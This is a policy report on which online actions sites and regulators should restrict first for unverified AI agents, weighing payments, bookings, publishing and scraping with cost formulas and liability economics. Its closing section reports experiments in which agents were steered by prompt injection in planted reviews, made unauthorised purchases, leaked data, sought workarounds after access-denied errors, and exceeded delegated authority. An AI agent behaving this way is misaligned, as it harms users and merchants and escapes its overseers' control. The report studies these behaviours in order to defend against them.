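# Which online actions to restrict first for unverified AI agents: payments, bookings, publishing and scraping

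## What unverified agents can do online and how sites can restrict them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as operating a web browser or calling an online service. Unlike a chatbot, it can book a hotel as well as suggest one. Meta and OpenAI both introduced consumer agents in September 2026. Meta launched Muse, and three weeks later OpenAI unveiled Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. Agents now log in to websites, buy, book, post and collect data, often without the site knowing who runs them or for whom they are acting. Platforms and regulators have to decide what to let these agents do and what to restrict first.

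### A trip, from search to review

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan and pay for four days in Lisbon on a budget of $1,500. Meta and OpenAI both advertise agents for errands like this. Meta's Muse can book travel, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, and OpenAI promises the same for Dots, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

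The agent first opens airline and hotel pages, tries different dates and copies the prices into a comparison. An action surface is a place online where a visitor can do one kind of thing, and here the agent is using the data-collection surface. Opening forty pages for one traveller is ordinary browsing done quickly. Most people would call it scraping if someone copied forty thousand pages and stored or resold the contents, but there is no sharp technical line between the two.

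The traveller has a loyalty account with a hotel chain, so the agent logs in. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots gained this ability on December 2, 2026, when OpenAI let them use a person's saved passwords. The agent then reserves a room with free cancellation. The traveller hasn't paid yet, but the hotel has one fewer room to offer other guests.

Next, the agent pays. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Muse can use Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that generates a one-time card to hide the traveller's real card details. Finally, back home, the traveller asks the agent to publish a review of the hotel. People who have never met the traveller or the agent will rely on that review.

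| Surface | Step in the errand | What the action changes | Needs an account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection (scraping, when done in bulk) | Comparing fares and rooms | Nothing on the site, but a copy now exists elsewhere | Not for public pages |
| Booking | Reserving the room | Stock that other customers can no longer take | Often |
| Payment | Buying the flight | Who holds the money | Often, though many shops offer guest checkout |
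| Publishing | Posting the review | What other people read and act on | Nearly always |

The table omits login because logging in gives access to most of the actions it lists. An agent using a logged-in browser can read private messages, change a delivery address, post under the account holder's name and spend from a stored card, so approving a login grants broad access. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user checks the address and approves the saved login once, and the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. That one approval covers both looking up a reservation and cancelling it.

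Some companies deliberately let agents create accounts. Since spring 2026, agents have been able to open an account with the network company Cloudflare, start a paid subscription, register a domain and deploy code (Computerworld, 2026). A human must first accept the terms of service but does not have to be involved after that.

Restricting unverified agents at login would cover most payments, bookings and posts, but it would miss guest checkout and the scraping of public pages. It would also shut out an agent that is only checking when a parcel will arrive. A site that wants to treat these cases differently has to set at least some conditions on individual actions.

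### Operator, user and authority

Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) defines terms for the parties involved. Rijo (2026) summarises them in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*: the user is the human who gives the instructions, and the operator runs the agent, usually as a managed service or consumer product. On the Lisbon errand, the traveller is the user and Meta or OpenAI is the operator. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own laptop is both user and operator.

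The traveller has also given the agent delegated authority, meaning permission to do certain things within stated limits, which here are Lisbon, four days and $1,500. An agent is unverified if the site cannot confirm its operator, its user or its authority, even if it can confirm the other two. A hotel might know that a request came from Meta's machines but not which customer sent it. Or it might recognise the customer's account but have no way to learn that the customer set a $1,500 limit. Neither gap means that anything is wrong. The choice of restriction matters because many unverified agents are carrying out legitimate tasks.

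Finding out who is behind an automated visitor can take real work, even when no one has a reason to hide it. *A Scanner Named ARWP* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes tracing an unfamiliar program that made 56 requests to the author's website in August 2026. The program was a simple script working through a fixed checklist, and it gave its own name, but an automated log report still misidentified it. A search led to an open-source project, and the eight network addresses matched machines on which GitHub, the code-hosting company, runs jobs for its users. hrbrmstr had established which software had visited and whose computers it had used, but not who had started the job.

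Delegated authority is also limited because a traveller who permits an agent to act for them cannot consent on the hotel's behalf. Whether the site must accept a customer's chosen agent is a separate question, and partly a legal one.

### Hosted agents and local agents

What a site can find out depends heavily on where the agent runs.

Muse and Dots are hosted agents. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a software-defined computer) in Meta's cloud and uses a built-in browser that the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Each Dot also gets its own cloud computer, as TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports. The site therefore exchanges data with the operator's machine and does not receive the familiar network address and cookies of the user's own phone or laptop.

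Cloudflare calls such an agent an intermediary and compares it with older ones such as VPNs, which relay a person's traffic through another computer. Sites could once block an intermediary and ask the visitor to switch it off. Cloudflare argues that this stops working when most traffic comes from agents, but Rijo points out that the company gives neither agents' current share of traffic nor a date when they will become the majority. Cloudflare also sells the tools that sites would use instead of blocking. Its description of what a site can see is better supported than its forecast.

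*How Agents Show Up* (Loosemore, 2026) reports a small test of what a website can observe when an agent visits. Over three days in early October 2026, Loosemore sent the agent Muse to look up a collection day on a live website about household bins. Nothing the site could observe when Muse arrived, including its internet address, revealed that it was an agent. Signs appeared only after the page's own script ran and Muse began clicking and typing. When Loosemore let Muse choose its own route, it skipped the browser, went straight to the site's API (an interface meant for programs) and identified itself on request.

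This was a single site, and a shop with no API would not get the same treatment. But the timing suggests that, if this holds more widely, rules are easier to enforce at a checkout or review form than at the first page view. A site has very little information about a visitor at the first request. By the later steps, it has had a chance to observe the visitor's behavior.

Meta could make Muse easier to identify by labelling its traffic, but so far it has done so only partly. Muse browses the web as the user (Manic, 2026, *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*). Around October 12, Meta began attaching a cryptographic signature to some requests, but few carried one by the end of that month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

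Hosting creates a second difficulty because many customers share one agent. If a shop blocks Muse over one fraudulent buyer, it also blocks every other customer who uses Muse. In November, Cloudflare announced a partial solution called a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the others.

Local agents run on the user's own device. *AI Agent Can't Log into Anything* describes a common design, used by OpenClaw and Nanobrowser among others, in which a browser extension connects the agent to the user's open copy of Chrome. The agent reads pages, fills in fields and clicks buttons in sessions the user started. This requires someone to install the extension and Chrome to be running. The site receives requests from the customer's usual device and IP address, with the customer's usual cookies. A login check doesn't stop the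 agent, because the user passed it before the agent began. Rules that recognise Meta's or OpenAI's machines also miss local agents, because the requests come from the user's device.

### The gates, from lightest to heaviest

A gate is any condition that a site sets before an action. The best-known instruction to automated visitors is robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists the pages that software may fetch. It is not quite a gate, because compliance is voluntary. The scanner that visited hrbrmstr's site read the file first and continued because the rules allowed it, but the file would not have stopped the scan if the programmer had decided to ignore it.

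The lightest restriction a site can enforce is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests one visitor may make in a given time. Gradient's *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents* observes that rate limits are based on human clicking speed, just as other checks are based on a customer having one device and a stable location. An agent planning one holiday may never reach the cap, but bulk collection will unless the operator spreads the requests across several addresses. The 56 requests in hrbrmstr's log came from eight addresses, an average of seven each, which few sites would notice as a burst.

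A challenge is a test meant to separate people from software. The familiar kind is the CAPTCHA, which asks the visitor to read distorted letters, pick out pictures or tick a box while the site examines how they do it. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer sent OpenAI's hosted browser to a password-protected dashboard, where it met a CAPTCHA. The reviewer had to take over by hand and complete several challenges before the agent could go in and collect the data. The CAPTCHA interrupted a legitimate user's work and established only that a person had been present at the point of entry.

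Friction is the time a gate takes, and the failures and abandoned tasks it causes, for people who have done nothing wrong. Cloudflare says agents "put up with friction no person would". They can also run around the clock and in parallel. A gate that relies on being tedious is therefore likely to lose honest customers before it discourages a determined operator.

Sites can use signed identity to check where an agent comes from. Under Web Bot Auth, the leading scheme, the agent signs its requests with a private key, and the site checks the signatures against a public key that the operator has posted on its own domain (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). A valid signature confirms who sent the request, but the site must still establish who the user is and what the user's limits are.

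Human confirmation stops the agent at a particular step until a person agrees. With ChatGPT Wallet, the payment tool that OpenAI introduced in November 2026, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Muse also checks with its user before it makes a purchase or sends an email. The agents' operators run these checks, so a shop that relies on them is trusting a company it may have no contract with. The checks may also become less strict, since Steele reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control over purchases. A site or a bank can instead require its own confirmation, for instance through a prompt in the bank's app.

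The strictest restriction a site can impose is to block an agent entirely. Several banks, retailers and travel companies have deliberately blocked personal agents, but sites also block agents by accident. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists security concerns and deliberate exclusion as reasons for blocking, along with misidentification, in which a site's defences mistake a shopping agent for a scraper.

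Sites can restrict each action differently. A hotel could let any agent read its room prices under a rate limit, ask for a signature before it holds a room, and require the guest's own confirmation before it charges a card. Many business systems already offer read-only access, which lets a user see information without changing or moving anything. Filtering tools are also becoming specific enough to support this approach. Cloudflare's customers can now block some agents only on pages that carry advertising.

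### Why the order matters

Platforms and regulators cannot put strong restrictions on everything at once, so they have to decide which actions to restrict first for agents they cannot verify: payments, bookings, publishing or scraping. A small booking site may have one engineer who understands its bot defences. A regulator can draft and enforce only so many rules at a time, and each one takes political attention as well as staff. Customers will put up with a limited amount of friction before they go elsewhere. Abuse can also move from a restricted part of the web to an unrestricted one, which is called displacement, so a badly chosen first restriction could simply shift the abuse.

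Traffic volume is probably a poor guide to which actions a site should restrict first. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that most agent visits the firm observed over a month went to product and search pages rather than checkout. A site that restricted the most common actions first would therefore start with reading, where a single request usually does the least harm.

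Sites can use three criteria to decide which actions to restrict first. Severity is how much harm an action can do to the user, the site or third parties. Reversibility is how much of that harm someone can undo, how fast and at whose expense. Enforceability is whether a restriction holds against an operator who wants to get around it.

The most harmful actions are not always the hardest to reverse. An unauthorised card payment can be severe, but the cardholder can dispute it through a chargeback, in which their bank reverses the payment and usually recovers the money from the merchant. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that purchases by agents will keep existing protections for eligible disputes. Those protections help the traveller, but the hotel may lose both the payment and the night it could have sold to someone else. Scraping a single page does the site almost no harm,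 but the site cannot recall the copy. A false review can be removed in a minute, but by then some people will have chosen a hotel because of it.

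## How to rank surfaces: severity, reversibility, enforceability and cost

Severity, reversibility and enforceability often point to different surfaces, so a site that wants to rank them needs a common unit. It also has to count what a gate costs legitimate users. Money is an imperfect unit for some of this, but it allows a direct comparison. Over a month, the net value of a gate on one kind of action is:

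N[q·g·L·(1−r) − (1−q)·w·b] − K

| Term | Meaning | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| N | Attempts by unverified agents | Volume |
| q | Share of attempts that are harmful | How common harm is |
| g | Share of harmful attempts the gate stops, after displacement | Enforceability |
| L | Average loss from one harmful act | Severity |
| r | Share of that loss someone recovers afterwards | Reversibility |
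| w | Share of legitimate attempts the gate blocks | Cost to legitimate users |
| b | Value that each blocked legitimate attempt loses | Cost to legitimate users |
| K | Running cost of the gate, plus friction for people | Fixed cost |

The first half of the bracket is the benefit. The formula multiplies the loss by 1−r because a gate only saves money that would otherwise not be recovered. The second half is the value that legitimate users lose when the gate blocks their agents.

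Harmful attempts include honest mistakes as well as fraud. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If the user had noticed in time, r would have been close to 1. Reversibility therefore depends on how quickly someone notices the problem as well as on the refund rules.

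The term g is a net figure. Suppose a checkout gate stops 90 of 100 fraudulent orders, but 10 of those 90 fraudsters then succeed through the shop's phone line. The gate has prevented 80 frauds, so g is 0.8.

N multiplies both the benefit and the cost to legitimate users, so if the bracket is negative, more traffic makes the gate worse.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A site receives 10,000 attempts a month from unverified agents (N), and 0.5% are harmful (q). The gate stops 80% of the harmful attempts (g), each of which would cost $800 (L). It also blocks 90% of legitimate attempts (w), at a cost of $2 each (b). Running the gate costs $5,000 a month, including friction for people (K).

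The gate stops 40 of the 50 harmful attempts, which prevents $32,000 of initial losses. It also turns away 8,955 legitimate attempts, which costs $17,910. With the running cost, the gate has to save $22,910 to break even.

If victims would recover only 10% of their losses from an instant transfer (r=0.1), the gate saves $28,800, for a net gain of $5,890. If they would recover 80% from a card purchase that the buyer can dispute (r=0.8), and every other number is the same, the gate saves only $6,400, for a net loss of $16,510. The gate breaks even when victims would recover about 28% of their losses.

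A confirmation step that stops as much harm and costs as much to run as the blunt gate, but blocks only 10% of legitimate attempts, would raise the net gain on instant transfers to $21,810 and reduce the net loss on card purchases to $590. Most of the blunt gate's loss on card purchases came from turning away honest customers.

A site with one engineer should also divide each gate's net value by the time it takes to build. It may make sense to build a gate worth $6,000 a month that takes a week before one worth $10,000 a month that takes three months.

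### Whose loss counts

The money a chargeback returns usually comes from the merchant. In the card example, if the merchant has already shipped the goods, the cardholder gets $640 of the $800 back and the merchant loses $640.

| Whose loss the calculation counts | Loss per fraud after the chargeback | Net monthly value of the blunt gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder only | $160 | −$16,510 |
| Merchant only | $640 | +$2,690 |
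| Cardholder and merchant | $800 | +$9,090 |

The cardholder's r is 0.8, but the combined r for both parties is zero. It would be higher if the merchant recovered something of value by stopping the parcel in time or reselling the hotel room. A regulator should count both parties' losses. An agent company that counts only its own users' losses will conclude that card purchases need little protection, even though merchants pay for the chargebacks.

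Making actions easier to undo can also make harm more common. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn that readily available "rollbacks", their term for voiding or undoing an agent's actions, create moral hazard. Developers have less reason to build good oversight, users have less reason to watch their agents, and whoever operates the rollback system bears the cost of the resulting failures. In the formula, a higher r can therefore lead to a higher q. Chan and colleagues suggest that insurance premiums, deductibles or co-payments could leave users with part of the cost.

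Banks can void fraudulent transactions and social media companies can take posts down, but many other services have no equivalent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful agent behaviour as less mature than other infrastructure for agents. A booking site should therefore not assume a high r just because banks have one.

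### Where averages mislead

The fifty harmful attempts in the example could each cost $800, or forty-nine could cost $100 and one $35,100, with the same average. A site that hasn't yet seen the large loss will set L at $100. For instant transfers, it will then calculate that the gate would lose $19,310 a month and decide not to build it.

Shavit and colleagues see a similar problem among firms that rush to adopt agents. An agent may succeed on average but fail in rare, important cases, which firms under competitive pressure can miss or ignore. Small error rates also compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a twenty-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. For payments, capping the size of a single transaction may be better than restricting all transactions, because a cap prevents the largest losses and blocks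 few ordinary purchases.

Averages also hide failures that happen all at once. Shavit and colleagues describe a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time and which has a few staff to handle those cases. If a shared fault takes down every chatbot at once, the staff can't cope and approvals stop. Agents built on similar models have similar weaknesses, so one malicious web page could hijack thousands of shopping agents in an afternoon. A disputes team used to fifty cases a month would fall behind, and r would drop just as harmful acts increased. Partly to contain incidents like this, Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agent traffic. A service could then suspend the agents' channel while people kept using the ordinary site.

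The harm from scraping depends on how much is copied in total. Forty thousand copied pages might let a competitor reproduce a whole hotel site, and multiplying the tiny loss from one page by forty thousand would not capture that harm. A false review can similarly cost each of 5,000 readers a dollar, too little for any of them to complain about. For harms like these, a site should estimate the loss from a whole campaign of copying or posting and treat the campaign as one harmful act.

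### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Economists have a separate argument for caution about irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with the example of a forest that the owner can preserve or clear for farming.

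The owner of a forest can clear it now, commit to preserving it forever, or wait to learn more about its value before deciding. A conventional study compares the expected values of only the first two options. In the OECD's example, waiting and then clearing the forest yields 140, while preserving it yields 320 if it proves very valuable and 60 if it proves less valuable. An owner who waits can therefore preserve it in the first case and clear it in the second. The quasi-option value is the amount by which the expected value of waiting exceeds that of the better immediate commitment.

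The owner of a website with an archive of hotel reviews faces a similar choice when deciding whether to let unverified agents copy it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that opening the archive would bring in $50,000 a year in referrals for two years. If the archive stays closed, the owner will learn after one year whether anyone will pay for exclusive access. There is a 50% chance that exclusive access will sell for $180,000. Otherwise, it will not sell.

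The site does best on average by staying closed for one year and then choosing whether to open. It then gets either $180,000 or $50,000, an average of $115,000, compared with $100,000 for opening now and an average of $90,000 for staying closed for both years. Comparing only the last two options would lead the site to open now. Waiting is worth $15,000 more than opening now because the site can't recall the copies if it opens and later finds a buyer.

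"Waiting" here means blocking agents from irreversible actions while evidence comes in. A regulator that allows those actions in the meantime is making the commitment that Arrow and Fisher warn against.

The argument applies only if the site is uncertain, the action is hard to reverse, and the site will learn something by waiting. A complete block can prevent that learning, because the site never sees what the agents would have done. A rate limit may be better, since it exposes only a small part of the archive and lets the site see who uses it. The economics of such partial measures is less settled. *Information and the concept of option value* finds that some standard conclusions need modification when the choice is a matter of degree.

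Gates can also cause irreversible losses. A customer whose agent can't book a room may move to a competitor and never return. The OECD also cites evidence that the value of waiting varies a lot. In a study of Costa Rican forests, Bulte and colleagues found that it mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of costs and benefits right. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues found that giving up the chance to learn more was equivalent to more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvements. It seems reasonable to estimate the main terms first, then use option value to decide close cases.

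Irreversibility is also hard to define. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. A yes-or-no label would therefore put a lost afternoon in the same category as a leaked medical record. Estimating r as a share, for a stated victim and period, partly avoids this problem.

### Liability afterwards or a gate beforehand

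Lawmakers could let agents act and make someone pay for any harm, instead of restricting actions in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party is likely to be sued, and how much each system costs to administer.

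Liability often has an advantage over regulation because an operator knows more about its own agent than a regulator does, and a uniform rule will be too strict for some agents and too lenient for others. Liability can also cost less to administer. Shavell (2012) shows that it has an enforcement advantage because courts examine a party's behaviour only after harm occurs, while regulators have to check compliance even when no harm occurs.

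However, lawsuits are expensive once they start. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Few people would sue over an $800 booking. A chargeback is useful partly because it gives the cardholder a cheaper remedy.

The other two factors are more of a problem for unverified agents. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a party spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If the party always had to pay for the full harm, h, it would minimise x + p(x)·h and take the right amount of care. But victims sue only with probability s, and the party can't pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises x + p(x)·s·min(h, y), and takes too little care whenever victims might not sue or the harm exceeds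 its assets.

In Shavell's numerical example, parties could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The regulator can't tell the parties apart, so it has to set one rule for all of them, and the best such rule requires each to spend $86.12 on care.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | Liability plus a $70 rule |
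| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | Liability plus a $76 rule |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | The $86.12 rule alone |

An operator that can't be traced has almost no chance of being sued. Liability then gives it almost no reason to take care, however rich it is, so any protection has to come from controls applied before the agent acts. This is the strongest case for restricting unverified agents in advance.

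Courts could try to compensate for a low chance of liability by raising damages. According to Shavell, damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the injurer is held liable. If an $800 fraud has a 1% chance of leading to liability, damages should be $80,000. But someone running an agent from a laptop may not have $80,000, and higher damages won't help if nobody can find the operator.

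Shavell discusses several remedies for injurers who can't pay, including minimum asset requirements and vicarious liability, which makes another party with some control over the injurer pay. A booking site could apply the first by asking unverified agents for a deposit, which it would refund to legitimate customers. It wouldn't need to know who the operator was. Lawmakers could make companies that host agents vicariously liable, although this wouldn't cover an agent on someone's own computer. For scraping, a small charge per request might work better. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell argues that a tax should supplement liability where injurers might escape a lawsuit.

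Better tracing would make liability more useful. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes exposing agents to canaries, which are pieces of distinctive content. An agent's vendor can later search its records for a canary to identify the agent's owner. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and a more elaborate kind still worked under attack. But the method requires a vendor with records to search. Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor an agent run locally, so reports from the sites it visits may be the only evidence.

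### Ranking by action, by operator, or not at all

The worked example also gives a reason not to rank whole surfaces. The same gate was worthwhile for instant transfers but wasteful for disputable card purchases, though both are payments. Bookings vary too, since a hotel may be able to resell a room booked with free cancellation but not one that a guest abandons on the night. A site that treats all payments or all bookings alike will block some actions unnecessarily and leave others exposed.

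Shavit and colleagues reach a similar position from the agent developer's side. They suggest that a person should approve actions such as large, irreversible financial transactions, while for actions that are easier to reverse, a record that the user can review afterwards may be enough. They also recognise that people who approve many actions may stop considering each one properly, and that an agent might get around a ban by emailing someone else and persuading them to take the forbidden action. A site that ranks individual actions therefore has to consider what an allowed action can lead to. For example, changing a delivery address moves no money, but it can redirect the next order.

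A site could also restrict agents by operator. This makes sense if some operators have much lower rates of fraud or error, because the site can then avoid blocking those operators' legitimate customers. Shavit and colleagues suggest that third parties could demand identification for interactions involving private data or financial transactions, while anonymity stays available in many other circumstances.

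Identifying the operator doesn't show that the agent is safe, though. An attacker can hijack a reputable company's agent, and certificates can give false reassurance. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Edelman, which found that websites certified by the privacy certifier TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without its certificate. Ranking by operator also doesn't settle what a site should let unidentified agents do.

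The remaining option is to restrict nothing and rely on liability. Shavell's conditions suggest that this could work when the operator is a large company with a traceable agent and enough money to pay claims, and the victims know they have been harmed. It could also spare legitimate users a lot of friction. It works badly when the operator is anonymous or the harm is spread so thinly that nobody sues.

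The most defensible approach is probably to rank actions for unverified agents and relax the restrictions for operators that sites can identify and hold liable. For example, a site might ask an anonymous agent for a deposit before holding a room, but waive the deposit for an operator that has agreed to cover no-shows.

### What theory cannot supply

The values of q, g and r can't be derived from theory. Chan and colleagues describe many kinds of infrastructure for agents but don't explicitly say which should come first.

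Each value is hard to measure. A site that counts only the fraud it detects will underestimate q, because undetected fraud looks like legitimate business. Measuring g requires checking whether the abuse moved to another site or surface, which the site with the gate usually can't see. The value of r varies with the payment method, the time it takes to notice the loss, and whose loss the calculation includes.

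Small errors in the estimates can change the decision. In the instant-transfer example, the gate gains $11,668 a month if 0.6% of attempts are harmful but loses $5,666 if only 0.3% are. It also has to stop about 64% of harmful attempts to break even. A site that sees the gate stop 80%, but doesn't notice that many of those attempts moved elsewhere, could keep a gate that loses money.

A site can sometimes rank two actions without knowing the exact values. If one causes larger losses, is harder to reverse, and is no worse on the other terms, the site should restrict it first. For example, an irreversible transfer comes before a disputable purchase of the same size, provided that the gate works equally well on both and the calculation counts only the payer's loss. Payments are harder to compare with false reviews or scraped archives. A false review, for instance, may do less damage per act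 than a payment but be much harder to stop or undo.

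## Experiments on agents allowed to buy, book and post

An agent with an honest user can still do harm in three ways. It can make a mistake, such as ordering the wrong size. Someone else can use a web page to trick it into working for them. Or it can go beyond the user's instructions. Researchers have measured all three, mostly in mock shops and simulated inboxes.

Such experiments are good for comparing agents and safeguards. They are much worse for estimating q, the share of real attempts that are harmful, because the researchers decide how difficult the tasks are and how often attacks occur. The results also go out of date quickly, and failure rates from 2025 are now mostly outdated.

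### Purchases

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that shopping agents often missed the better deal on a mock shop page with eight products. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 bought a more expensive one about 9% of the time. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 passed it over in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4o in 71.7%. Sellers could exploit such habits without trickery. When an AI seller rewrote a product's description to suit the buying agents, the product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average.

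*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with restaurants' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so a quick reply gave a restaurant 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did. When the agents started from a hundred search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

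Studies from 2026 use longer shopping lists, and the errors are more serious. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) ran 100 shopping trials on each of eight models that anyone can download. On errands for several items, the models succeeded 30% to 67% of the time. Qwen3-30B often ran out of turns before finishing, while Qwen3.5-35B tended to put too much in the cart.

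*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) shows that small error rates compound over long lists. As the number of requirements grew, the failure rate for each one rose only from about 4.8% to 6.6%, but the share of baskets that met every requirement fell sharply. *Shopping Companion* (2026) categorized 69 failed GPT-5 runs. In 27 of them, the agent said a product had a feature it had never checked, and in nine it chose several products when the user wanted one.

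A shopper who notices a wrong item can usually return it, but manipulation of the agent is harder to notice. The main technique is prompt injection, which means placing instructions for the agent in content it will read. A language model receives the user's request and the page's text together and can't reliably tell which instructions to follow, so anyone who can write a product review can try to instruct the agent.

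Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested attacks on browser agents in a mock online shop. The attackers could do only what real reviewers and sellers can, such as post a review, choose a star rating or edit a product's details. Over 1,872 runs, the instructions they planted achieved the attacker's goal between 42% and 69% of the time, depending on the browser agent and whether it used GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models date from 2025, so current agents probably resist these attacks better.

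The pattern in these results may last longer than the exact success rates. Attacks promoting a particular product succeeded in 71% of runs on one agent and 79% on the other when the product was in the category the user wanted, but in only about 30% when it wasn't. Attacks on the user worked about half the time and disrupted the user's task in fewer than one run in five. Someone who asked for headphones and received a slightly worse pair may never complain. The card payment can still be reversed in principle, but nobody will reverse it, so r is close to zero.

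Agents also spend money without being tricked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user.

| Share of runs with this outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
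|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the older model, the policy prevented about four-fifths of the unauthorised transactions. Switching to the newer model without the policy gave a similar reduction. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so 4.3% is not an estimate of how often everyday purchases would be unauthorised. But even in the best configuration, transactions went wrong about three times as often as messages, which is some evidence for restricting payments before posts.

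### Bookings

A booking can go wrong because the agent doesn't know whether it has already made it. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a trip-planning task in which the site passes the agent's first request for the outbound journey to the operator but doesn't confirm the result. An agent that tries again will hold two tickets if the first request went through, while one that moves on will leave the traveller without a way to get there if it didn't. The task has a version for each case, and the agent can tell which it is in only by checking the list of bookings. In a further version, the conference dates change midway, and an agent that keeps the old ones fails.

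Both errors leave less stock for other customers. A site could prevent many of them without restricting agents by showing a clear confirmation and a page listing current bookings, which would also help people.

Some booking errors don't affect benchmark scores. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines airline-booking runs that a benchmark marked as successful. In one, the customer asked to pay with a travel certificate, but the agent used a gift card. It had also spent 16 turns discussing the wrong reservation before the customer corrected it. The run still earned full marks because the final flight record matched the answer key. Failure rates based only on the final record are therefore too low.

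Badly built forms cause further mistakes. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes 100 purpose-built tests by the web consultancy MERJ. In one, the testers put misleading text in two buttons' accessibility labels, which screen readers and many agents rely on, and asked an agent to save a document. It clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs. Zecchini warns that agents may now pass tests they failed in December. MERJ sells help with such problems, but the result is easy to believe. On a reservation page, the same mistake could lose someone their room.

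Attackers can make agents cancel orders. One attack that Wang and colleagues tested used a malicious review to do this, and it succeeded in 56% of runs with GPT-5 and 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers gave the review a high star rating that didn't match its text, the success rate fell to 19% with GPT-5 and didn't change with Gemini. The drop offers little protection, because a real attacker chooses the rating as well as the text.

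A refusal from a site doesn't always stop an agent. OpenAI placed its models in work settings where they had just hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The tests were mostly low-stakes and ran without OpenAI's other safeguards. Still, to keep agents away from its last few rooms, a booking site should enforce the limit on its own servers rather than rely on an error message.

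### Messages and posts

Experimenters seem to have tested private messages more than public posts. For Dots, OpenAI sent the agents batches of 500 simulated emails. About a third were malicious and were designed to extract private information, have mail forwarded or divert payments. None of the 16,600 malicious emails worked. An automated attacker then refined individual emails over 2,638 attempts, also without success.

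Human testers found some attacks that worked when the user had given very broad permission or when the attacker combined several channels, though these took a lot of preparation and were hard to repeat. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response. Impersonation may be a wider problem, since *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September 2026 system card, lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation among Mythos 5.1's relative weaknesses.

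Agents also exceed their delegated authority more often in longer sessions. OpenAI gave Dots an initial task, a series of related tasks and then a final task, and changed what the agent could do along the way, often without telling it directly. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one job into another or editing a shared document, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten. None caused serious harm, but a small disclosure could be harder to take back in a public post than in a shared document.

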